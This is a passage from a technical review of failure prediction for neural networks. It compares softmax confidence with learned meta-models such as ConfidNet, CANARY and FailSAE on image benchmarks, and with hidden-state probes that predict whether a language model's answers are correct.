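|---|---|---|---|
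| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| House numbers | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When trained on held-out images, ConfidNet did worse than the softmax score in three of the five cases, probably because the network made too few errors on those images for ConfidNet to learn from. In MNIST, the held-out tenth of the 60,000 training images is 6,000, and a network with over 97% accuracy gets fewer than 180 of those wrong. The remaining 54,000 can supply several times as many errors, even though the network has already trained on them.

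On CIFAR-100, where errors were plentiful, training ConfidNet on held-out images worked slightly better than training it on the base network's training images. The base network was 95.6% accurate on its 45,000 training images but only 66.0% accurate on the 5,000 held-out ones, so it made about 2,000 errors on the training images and nearly as many, about 1,700, on the much smaller held-out set. The held-out errors were also more typical of those the network would make later.

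A larger held-out set would supply more errors on MNIST too, but it would leave less data for training the base network. Corbière and colleagues say that the number of available errors limits their method, and they suggest creating more errors artificially, for example by distorting images.

Using the true-class probability as the training target partly makes up for the shortage of errors. A label of 1 or 0 treats a right answer with a probability of 0.55 the same as one with 0.99, but the true-class probability separates them, so ConfidNet can learn from right answers as well as errors. Training ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 with right-or-wrong labels instead lowered its average precision from 0.499 to 0.480. The softmax score had an average precision of 0.454, so more than half of ConfidNet's gain over it didn't depend on the new target.

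*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with one of the same researchers, went back to training on right-or-wrong labels. It predicts the failures of vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Its training gives errors extra weight, so that with nine right answers for every wrong one, an error counts about 2.3 times as much as a right answer. This worked better than predicting the size of the model's error, as ConfidNet and similar methods do. A likely reason is that the vision-language models had not trained on the task's own images, so they made plenty of errors on them. Even so, most existing methods struggled to beat the model's top probability in the paper's tests, but ViLU beat it.

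### A wider test

Jaeger and colleagues, at the German Cancer Research Center, had three complaints about how researchers evaluated such methods. First, four research communities were working on the same problem with different measures and baselines, so nobody had compared some closely related methods. Second, most tests used only images from the same source as the training data, or added only images of unknown classes, although the stated purpose was to keep classifiers safe under many kinds of changes in conditions. Finally, researchers working on unfamiliar images measured how well a method recognised them as unfamiliar, rather than how well it predicted whether the network would fail.

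The benchmark covers six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, iWildCam (wild animals photographed by automatic cameras), CAMELYON-17 (tissue slides that may contain tumours) and BREEDS (everyday photographs in 13 broad categories). Besides ordinary test images, it includes 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, new varieties of known classes, new camera sites and hospitals, and classes the network has never seen. The main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted answers.

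None of the methods from the literature that were tested in the benchmark beat the softmax score across this range. The table gives the average error rates, in percent, of ConfidNet and the softmax score on convolutional networks.

| Test images | Average error, softmax | Average error, ConfidNet | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 6.2% | 14.3% | 0.891 | 0.708 |
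| iWildCam, new camera sites | 7.0% | 14.4% | 0.903 | 0.779 |
| BREEDS | 0.82% | 0.83% | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| BREEDS, new varieties | 17.5% | 17.6% | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| CAMELYON-17 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| CAMELYON-17, new hospital | 14.3% | 13.2% | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 7.3% | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.53% | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.9% | 0.865 | 0.878 |
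| House numbers | 0.49% | 0.48% | 0.929 | 0.929 |

ConfidNet did better than the benchmark's main result suggests. It halved the average error on tissue slides and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, as in the original tests. It did much worse only on iWildCam, where the average error more than doubled.

The cause of that failure is unclear. Jaeger and colleagues say that none of their results are due to faulty reimplementation, but their published check of ConfidNet used only the datasets from the original work. They trained it for eight passes through the data on iWildCam, compared with 220 on CIFAR-10. But short training can't be the whole explanation, because ConfidNet got its best result, on the tissue slides, after only four passes.

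The CIFAR-100 result is stranger, because ConfidNet had the higher AUROC but also the higher average error. For each method, the researchers used validation images to choose whether to train the base network with dropout, which switches off random units during training. As a result, the softmax score was tested on a network with 75.1% accuracy, and ConfidNet on one with 73.3%. Elsewhere in the study, the softmax score had an average error of 7.7% on a network that was also 73.3% accurate. ConfidNet's average error was lower, at 7.3%, so it probably lost to the softmax score on this measure because its base network was weaker.

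ConfidNet's closest competitor was Monte Carlo dropout, another form of the softmax score. It runs the network many times on each image, with different units switched off each time, and averages the probabilities. This made the answers more accurate, and average error fell to 6.7% on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet still ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875, but its average error was higher because Monte Carlo dropout gave fewer wrong answers. Monte Carlo dropout used 50 runs of the network per image in this study, whereas the ordinary softmax score needs one.

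Jaeger and colleagues also found that low numerical precision can weaken the softmax score. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability of 0.99999999 is rounded to exactly 1, so many very confident answers tie and can't be ranked. For a highly accurate vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.69 with 16-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. A meta-model could therefore appear to gain 0.09 over the 32-bit score just by avoiding ties. For the convolutional networks in the table, the difference between 32 and 64 bits was negligible.

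*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory as the benchmark, shows that the benchmark's main measure gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence scores. With ten answers ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 to the sum of the ten error rates, while an error in fourth place adds only 1.10. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the total number of answers, accepted or not, so the two errors add 1.0 and 0.7. This substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets, so small differences in the table above aren't a good reason to prefer one method over another.

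### The same result in medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar conclusion with the opposite choice of measure. They preferred AUROC because the average error rate mixes the quality of the confidence score with the accuracy of the base network. They largely avoided this mixing by keeping the network's design and use of dropout in training the same wherever possible.

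The benchmark compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. No method consistently beat the softmax score, which had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. But it still missed many errors at a reasonable rate of false alarms.

The benchmark omitted ConfidNet's second stage of training, so it tested what five extra layers could learn from the penultimate layer alone. Another of the nine, DOCTOR, ranks answers by the sum of the squared softmax probabilities. ConfidNet would converge to this score if the base network's probabilities were accurate, but DOCTOR computes it without any training. DOCTOR didn't consistently beat the softmax score either.

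Trust Score did well on some datasets but significantly worse than the softmax score on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. When Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the hidden states for those two tasks, the classes overlapped more than they did for the other tasks. Distances between hidden states predict errors poorly when the base network hasn't separated the classes well, which is also when it makes the most errors.

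Little had changed by late 2026. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes the softmax score as a strong baseline that more elaborate methods rarely beat at detecting errors. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), combining softmax confidence with a measure of distance between hidden features made error detection worse on a ten-class image task. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), covered in the next section, also includes the softmax score among its baselines.

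### Flipping the answer

There is a reason to expect small gains when the base network is good. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A meta-model picks out 50 of the answers and correctly estimates that each has only a 30% chance of being right. Of those 50, 15 are right and 35 are wrong. Reversing all 50 would make 35 right and 15 wrong, raising the network's accuracy from 90% to 92%.

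In a two-class task, a meta-model that can reliably identify answers that are more likely wrong than right can also improve the base network, by flipping them. If the information it needs is easy to extract from the penultimate layer, the base network's final layer should usually have learned to use it, since it takes the same activations as input. Hidden states are more useful when training has gone wrong, as it did with Chen and colleagues' corrupted labels.

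A meta-model can still improve the ranking even if it finds no answers worth changing. Suppose the base network gives all 1,000 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 900 are right. Every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. If a meta-model divides them into 500 answers that are 99% likely to be right and 500 that are 81% likely, the AUROC rises to 0.75. Every answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, so none should be changed, but a human reviewer now knows which half to check.

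The limit is also looser with more classes. If "dog" has a 40% chance of being right and the nine other classes share the remaining 60%, "dog" may still be the best answer. A low chance of success means the answer needs checking, but not which answer should replace it.

Flipping an answer is also not always desirable, even when it would raise accuracy. For the X-ray and retina tasks, Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold for a positive diagnosis so that 20% of healthy cases in the validation data would trigger a false alarm. With such a threshold, a positive answer may be worth giving even when it is more likely wrong than right, because missing a disease is worse than an unnecessary check.

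One task in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark is to classify tissue slides as tumour or no tumour. The base network was 94.0% accurate. ConfidNet raised the AUROC from 0.892 to 0.956 without changing any of the network's answers, which shows how much room there can be for better ranking.

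## What the last hidden layer adds to the softmax score

ConfidNet trained a second network on the penultimate layer and rarely beat the softmax score by much. Two methods from autumn 2026 also use the penultimate layer. CANARY adds one measurement from that layer to the softmax score, using a single tuned weight. It almost never did worse than the softmax score alone, but it usually did only slightly better. FailSAE trains a large failure predictor on the penultimate layer of CLIP, a vision-language model. It beat the methods it was compared with by several points, but the comparison did not include the softmax score.

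### What a small predictor can extract

The penultimate layer holds at least as much information about success as the softmax score, because the score is computed from it. This follows from the data processing inequality, which doesn't account for how hard that information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain plenty of information about an opponent's plans in the classical sense, though a reader who can't decrypt them learns nothing. The paper therefore measures information relative to a particular kind of predictor, such as a linear classifier. By this measure, computation such as decryption can create usable information, so a later layer can contain more of it than an earlier one.

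Alain and Bengio point out that training directly pushes the last layer towards a form in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. Ordinary training doesn't similarly push the layer to make the network's errors easy to separate from its right answers.

The penultimate layer also lacks whatever earlier layers discarded. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine ImageNet classifiers. In seven, the share of the variance the decoder recovered fell from nearly 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, excluding layers with one-pixel filters. How much a layer compressed its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. Wider decoders recovered more, so these figures are lower bounds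 on what the layers keep.

### One number from 768

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim, at Yonsei University in Seoul, argue that the softmax score has a structural blind spot. Their main example is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer whose penultimate layer produces 768 numbers per image. The final step computes the logit of each of 1,000 classes with a weight vector wₖ, and pₖ is that class's softmax probability. If a is the class that the network chose, a small change in the hidden state affects the top probability according to the gradient

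∇pₐ = pₐ ( wₐ − Σₖ pₖ wₖ )

This is a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. A small step in any direction at right angles to it leaves the softmax score almost unchanged.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because any smooth score that reduces 768 numbers to one, even a perfect estimate of the chance of success, has 767 such directions. The gradient also differs from image to image, so these directions change too. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their statement is local and gives only a necessary condition: a useful second score must vary in directions where the softmax score doesn't.

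ViT-B/16 maps the 768 numbers in its last hidden state to 1,000 logits, which can preserve all the information in that state. The softmax score loses information because it reduces those logits to one probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67, and so do logits of 2, 0.62 and 0.62, although only the first set has a clear runner-up. A black-box meta-model that uses all the logits can distinguish the two sets, so the softmax score's blind spot doesn't by itself show that a meta-model needs hidden states.

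ResNet-50's penultimate layer has 2,048 numbers, but the network outputs only 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 independent directions in that layer therefore have no effect on any logit, and only a white-box meta-model can use them.

### How CANARY works

CANARY starts with the hidden states of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these states vary most, and CANARY removes the top 512. What remains of an image's hidden state h(x) is the residual

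r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ)

where μ is the average hidden state and the columns of V are the 512 directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions. Shin and Kim reason that the main directions mostly separate the classes, which the softmax score already reflects.

CANARY then compares the residual with those of correctly classified training images from the predicted class. If the network predicts "dog", CANARY measures the distance to the 100th nearest dog residual. A large distance means the image is unusual for a dog.

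Distances and probabilities have different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles among correctly classified validation images. If 10% of those images have a larger distance than the new one, its distance percentile s_r is 0.10. If 40% of them have a top probability no higher than the new image's, its softmax percentile s_m is 0.40. The final score is

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

Shin and Kim tune only the weight w for each network. They choose the value that gives the highest AUROC on ordinary validation images and keep it for all other tests. For ViT-B/16, w is 0.95, so the unusual distance in the example lowers the combined percentile (e^S) only from 0.40 to 0.37. For EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier with a weaker softmax score, w is 0.70 and the combined percentile falls to 0.26.

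CANARY is a borderline case of a learned meta-model because it tunes only the combination of the two scores and doesn't train a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones. A shortage of failures therefore matters less than it did for ConfidNet, but CANARY needs access to the network's training images and their labels. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take about 0.6 GB, and scoring an image takes an extra 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card.

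CANARY can't detect a failure if the image's hidden state is typical of the wrong class. For example, a cat image whose hidden state lies among those of ordinary dog images gets a good distance score for "dog".

### An advantage that nearly disappears

Shin and Kim chose this design through a factorial experiment on ViT-B/16. They varied which directions to remove, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with its predicted class or with all training images. When they used the distance score alone, comparing with the predicted class raised the AUROC by 0.056. The choice of directions changed it by 0.021, and the choice of distance measure by 0.015.

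Adding the softmax score shrank the 5.6-point advantage to about 0.2 points and left a similarly small advantage on the other networks. The top probability already largely measures how well an image fits the predicted class. Hidden states in language models are redundant in much the same way, as a later section describes.

Shin and Kim kept the class-specific comparison because it helped on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are especially difficult to classify. On these photographs, it improved on the softmax score for every network, whereas comparing with all training images made the score worse for ViT-B/16.

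The same experiments suggest that the first step, removing the main directions, may be unnecessary. When Shin and Kim varied the number of directions removed, starting from none, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. This casts doubt on their conclusion that a distance score adds something new only if it leaves out the main directions. They explain the small change by saying that the softmax score makes those directions redundant whether or not CANARY removes them. If so, the step isn't needed for the result, and its practical benefit is that the stored vectors are shorter.

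How the two scores are combined matters more. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati trained a logistic regression on the top probability, the spread of the probabilities and the distance to the centre of the predicted class. Its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.923 for the softmax score alone. Among the 5,000 answers that each method ranked as most reliable, 34 were wrong for the logistic regression and 8 for the softmax score.

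The regression had only 76 errors in its training data, and it was trained to give accurate probabilities, not a good ranking. Gogulapati suggests that most correct answers had nearly identical top probabilities, so a little noise from the distance could reorder them. CANARY uses percentiles, which spread these answers out, and chooses its weight for ranking. Both probably help avoid the problem. The ShiftGuard result comes from a single training run with a very simple distance, so it is weak evidence about how better distances would perform.

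### Results in 385 conditions

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers in 77 conditions each. The conditions were 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the smallest area possible at the network's accuracy. By this measure, CANARY matched or beat the softmax score in 382 of the 385 tests. By AUROC, it did so in 379 and trailed by at most 0.0002 in the other six.

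The 385 conditions are far from independent, since 75 of the 77 for each network use corrupted copies of the same photographs. A score that gives the softmax percentile 95% of the weight is also unlikely to perform much worse than the softmax score alone. Even so, none of the 19 other methods was as reliable. The closest was a version of SIRC, which combines the softmax score with the size of the residual but ignores the predicted class. Its AUROC matched or beat the softmax score's in 215 conditions and was up to 0.039 lower in the rest.

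The table orders the networks by how well the softmax score did on ordinary ImageNet images. The last three columns are averages over the 77 conditions.

| Network | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Weight on softmax | Softmax AUROC | CANARY AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
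| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

CANARY adds more when the softmax score performs worse on ordinary images, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To rule out differences in architecture, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with a softmax AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.0008, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. A user could check how well the softmax score performs on ordinary images before deciding whether to install CANARY.

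These gains are small in absolute terms. For EfficientNet-B4, CANARY ranks the right answer above the wrong one in about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of right and wrong answers. The average error rate among accepted answers falls by 0.95 percentage points for EfficientNet-B4 and by 0.04 for ViT-B/16. The largest gain reported for any single dataset or group of corruptions is on ImageNet-R, where CANARY raises EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.841.

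The number of directions missing from the logits doesn't predict the gain. ResNet-50 has at least 1,048 of them and gained 0.0012, while Swin-B has as few as 24 and gained 0.0079.

CANARY also misses some useful information in the penultimate layer. On ImageNet-R, a score called fDBD, based on how far the hidden state is from the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on all five networks. For ViT-B/16, it raised the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.856, while CANARY reached 0.829. But averaged over all 77 conditions, fDBD's AUROC for that network was 0.815, well below the softmax score's 0.854. To benefit from fDBD, a user would have to know in advance what kind of images to expect.

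### A repair that uses only the output

If a poor softmax score is what gives CANARY room to improve, it may be possible to fix the score without hidden states. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared scores that use only the logits. One of the best subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit and then computes

score = (z_max − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖ₚ

The denominator raises the absolute value of each centred logit to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root of the sum. Its only tuned number is p, and a large p makes the score depend mostly on the highest logits.

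Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one photograph a top logit of 6 and all other classes 0. It gives a second photograph a top logit of 6, a runner-up of 5.5 and all other classes −2. The first photograph's softmax score is only 0.29, even though no class comes close to the top one, because the other 999 classes together have most of the probability. The second photograph's score is 0.52, even though its top two classes are nearly tied. With p = 5, the normalised scores are 1.00 and 0.90, so the first photograph ranks higher.

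Logit normalisation clearly improved the ranking for 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers. It raised the AUROC on ordinary images from 0.822 to 0.877 for an EfficientNet-B4 and from 0.824 to 0.877 for a ConvNeXt-B. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune p almost optimally. For the other 26 classifiers, none of the output-only methods did noticeably better than the softmax score.

These gains are several times larger than CANARY's, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Cattelan and Silva started with versions of the networks that had worse softmax scores. Shin and Kim didn't include logit normalisation among the 19 methods they compared with CANARY, so it isn't clear how much CANARY would add to a softmax score already improved by normalisation. The added value of hidden states should be measured against the best score computed from the output, which isn't always the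 softmax score.

Label smoothing, a common training technique, explains some of the weak softmax scores. It trains a network to give the true class a probability of, say, 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over all classes. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it consistently worsened the ranking of right and wrong answers, even when it improved accuracy. Label smoothing lowers the top logit more when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. On ImageNet, their label-smoothed networks could accept almost no images if the error rate had to stay below 1%.

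Normalising the logits largely reversed the damage, without any information from the hidden layers. Training had also damaged the output in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where class probes on the hidden layers helped to make up for it.

### FailSAE: training on readable features

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, train a failure predictor and try to make its features understandable to people. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. It learns by minimising

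‖SAE(z) − z‖² + λ‖f(z)‖₁

where z is the hidden state of one patch of the image, f(z) is its list of features and SAE(z) is the reconstruction from that list. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features.

FailSAE has 49,152 features. It averages each one over all patches of an image, keeps the 300 highest averages and passes them to a five-layer network. This network predicts one of four labels: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary image, an error on a corrupted image, or an error caused by a deliberate attack. In training, the autoencoder first learns to reconstruct hidden states. The five-layer network then learns to predict failures while the autoencoder stays frozen, and finally both train together.

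The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing correct answers from all three kinds of error. SSL and SuperMentor train a network on the images themselves, and ORCA-R applies rules to human-defined concepts. The methods that use the raw hidden states and the frozen autoencoder are reduced versions of FailSAE.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-R | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.605 |
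| SSL | 0.871 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| Raw hidden states | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| FailSAE, frozen autoencoder | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

FailSAE was ahead on all three datasets, but the comparison left out the softmax score, so we can't calculate how much the hidden states add to it. This matters because most methods in the ViLU study had difficulty beating the top softmax probability of similar models. FailSAE was also trained on the same kinds of corruption and attack used in the test, whereas CANARY's weight was tuned only on ordinary images.

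The sparse features can't contain more information than the hidden states they come from, so their advantage must be that they make that information easier to use. With the autoencoder frozen, they raised the AUROC by about 0.05 over raw hidden states. Training the autoencoder on failures added another 0.11 to 0.12. Most of the improvement came from retraining part of the system to recognise failures, as with ConfidNet's second stage, although retraining the autoencoder also used additional training data.

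Shin and Kim had also tried a sparse autoencoder in place of principal component analysis, which made their distance score about two points worse. This doesn't contradict FailSAE's results, because Shin and Kim used the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, while Ma and colleagues use the autoencoder's features.

To find out what a feature represents, Ma and colleagues look at the ten images that activate it most strongly. Some features respond to acoustic guitars, for example, and others to monarch butterflies. Training on failures made the features more specific. On average, the ten images had the variety of about four equally common classes, down from about six. Of the 5% of features with the strongest activations, people judged 25.5% to represent a consistent class, compared with 18.6% for a standard autoencoder.

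The most active features also differ between successes and failures. Of the 1,000 features most often active for right answers, 703 were specific to particular classes, compared with 586 of the 1,000 for errors on ordinary images. When corruption made CLIP misclassify photographs of triumphal arches, a feature for the underside of an arch was among those that dropped out of the most active set. These patterns describe groups of failures and don't establish what caused any particular one.

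Ma and colleagues also used FailSAE to correct errors. On images where an attacker had pasted a disruptive patch, Ma and colleagues covered one region at a time until the predicted chance of a right answer rose above 85%, then had CLIP classify the covered image. This corrected 81.2% of such failures on ImageNet. The procedure uses only the failure predictor's output, so it doesn't depend on readable features. A second technique changes the features directly. In one example, switching off the features associated with "automobile" changed CLIP's wrong answer to the right one, "truck". Ma and colleagues don't report how often this works.

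## Reading the correctness of a language model's answer from its hidden states

An image classifier gives each answer a single probability, but a language model gives a separate probability to each token it writes, so its output can be turned into a confidence score in several ways. It also produces far more hidden states. Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers, produces 1,600 of them for a 50-token answer. Probes that predict correctness from these hidden states have often beaten output scores by wider margins than the meta-models for image classifiers did. But the margin depends heavily on the questions, and a probe trained on one task rarely works well on a very different one.

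### From given statements to generated answers

The forerunner of these probes classified sentences that the model had read rather than generated. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed each sentence to a language model, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and trained a small neural network on these states to tell the true sentences from the false. They tested it each time on a topic left out of its training. With the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly whether the sentences were true, OPT did only slightly better than guessing.

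Predicting whether a model's own answers will be right is a different task from judging sentences it is given. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had written, and its accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% with an adjusted threshold. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced both sets of results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. Layer 20 of 32 worked best for the sentences that OPT only read, while the last few layers worked best for the sentences it wrote.

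In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a language model's own answers. They had the model answer questions with known solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. They marked each answer right or wrong against the reference answer, leaving out refusals. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the hidden state at one layer and one token of each answer. They used validation questions to choose the layer for each token position.

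Grading a language model's answers is harder than grading image classifications, because a right answer can be worded in many ways. A program that checks for "New York City" will mark "NYC" wrong, which gives the probe an incorrect training label. Some researchers therefore grade with another language model, which makes fewer of these mistakes but takes more compute.

### The tokens that carry the answer

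Earlier probes usually took the hidden state at the end of the question or at the end of the model's full response. At the end of the question, the model hasn't written an answer yet, so a probe there has to give every attempt at the same question the same score, even if some attempts are right and others are wrong. At the end of the response, the hidden state may mostly reflect what the model wrote after its answer. For example, if a model asked for the capital of Connecticut writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the final hidden state may have more to do with "an iconic city" than with whether "Hartford" is right.

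Orgad and colleagues instead use the exact answer tokens, those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In the example, these are the tokens of "Hartford". Another language model finds them in the text, which adds a step to each use of the probe.

The researchers trained probes at every layer and token of Mistral-7B's answers. The AUROC followed a consistent pattern: it was already high just after the question, fell as the model wrote its introductory words, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again near the end of the text, but not as far. Middle and later layers usually gave the best results. *HARISSA* (2026) also reports that the hidden state after an answer predicts correctness better than the one before it.

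The table compares these probes with scores from the model's output. The lowest logit is the lowest raw score the model gives to any token in its answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Winobias tests whether a model matches pronouns to people without relying on gender stereotypes, and Math contains mathematical problems. The figures are AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B.

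| Score | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole text | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
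| Probe, last token of text | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe on the exact answer had the highest AUROC in every column. Probing there instead of at the last token of the text raised AUROC by up to 0.18. Output scores often improved too when computed over the exact answer, so a fair comparison must also compute them there. On Llama's mathematical answers, the lowest logit over the exact answer reached an AUROC of 0.89, which was higher than a probe on the last token and within 0.06 of the best probe. On Llama's trivia answers, the best probe was only 0.04 ahead.

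The largest gaps are on Winobias, where no output score exceeded 0.63. But the probe reached 0.80 or more at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Much of its advantage may therefore come from learning which kinds of sentence the model gets wrong, which a second model might learn from the sentences themselves (a later section examines this). The probe was also trained on graded answers from the same dataset, while the output scores needed no training. These comparisons show only which score is better on its own. The next section covers how much hidden states add to a meta-model that already uses the output.

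### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Orgad and colleagues also had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. For some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. For others, it produced more than ten different answers, or alternated between a right answer and a wrong one. The researchers then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of a single answer.

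The probes were good at recognising questions to which a model gave many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models, but their AUROCs for consistent errors were only 0.59 to 0.67. This limits their use for catching errors, because asking the model again would reveal varying answers but not consistent errors.

In another test, using the probe to choose among the 30 answers made the model more accurate on all three tasks in the table above. The gain was small when the model was usually right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which it showed no preference for the right answer. Those groups also left the most room for improvement. Orgad and colleagues present this as a diagnostic, not a way to correct errors, but it shows that a probe can sometimes separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

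### Ranking answers to the same question

An ordinary AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. Suppose a model can say who wrote famous books but not obscure ones. A score that measured only how famous the book was would have a high AUROC, even though it didn't depend on the model's answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing only answers to the same question.

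They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method. For one question, it is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

In principle, the researchers would average K over every phrasing of the question, but they used one phrasing to save computation. They call it full knowledge when K is 1, which means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. External knowledge is K computed with a score based on the model's token probabilities. Internal knowledge is K computed with a score, such as the output of a probe on a hidden state, that can also use the model's intermediate computations. They say that the model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score and the difference is statistically significant.

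One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2-9B's answers and for the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the researchers added because the model never produced it.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
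| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The probability of producing each answer ranks three of them correctly, so K is 0.375. P(True) ranks five correctly, for a K of 0.625, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. But the probe gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. The probe would help a user choose among these answers, but a user who accepted only answers above 50% would reject them all.

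Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added its most likely answer, plus the reference answer if it was missing. The training and test questions shared no people, companies or works, so the probe couldn't rely on memorised facts when tested. They trained it mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one from the same model. They reasoned that hidden states are unlikely to separate right from wrong answers if the model has no information about the fact.

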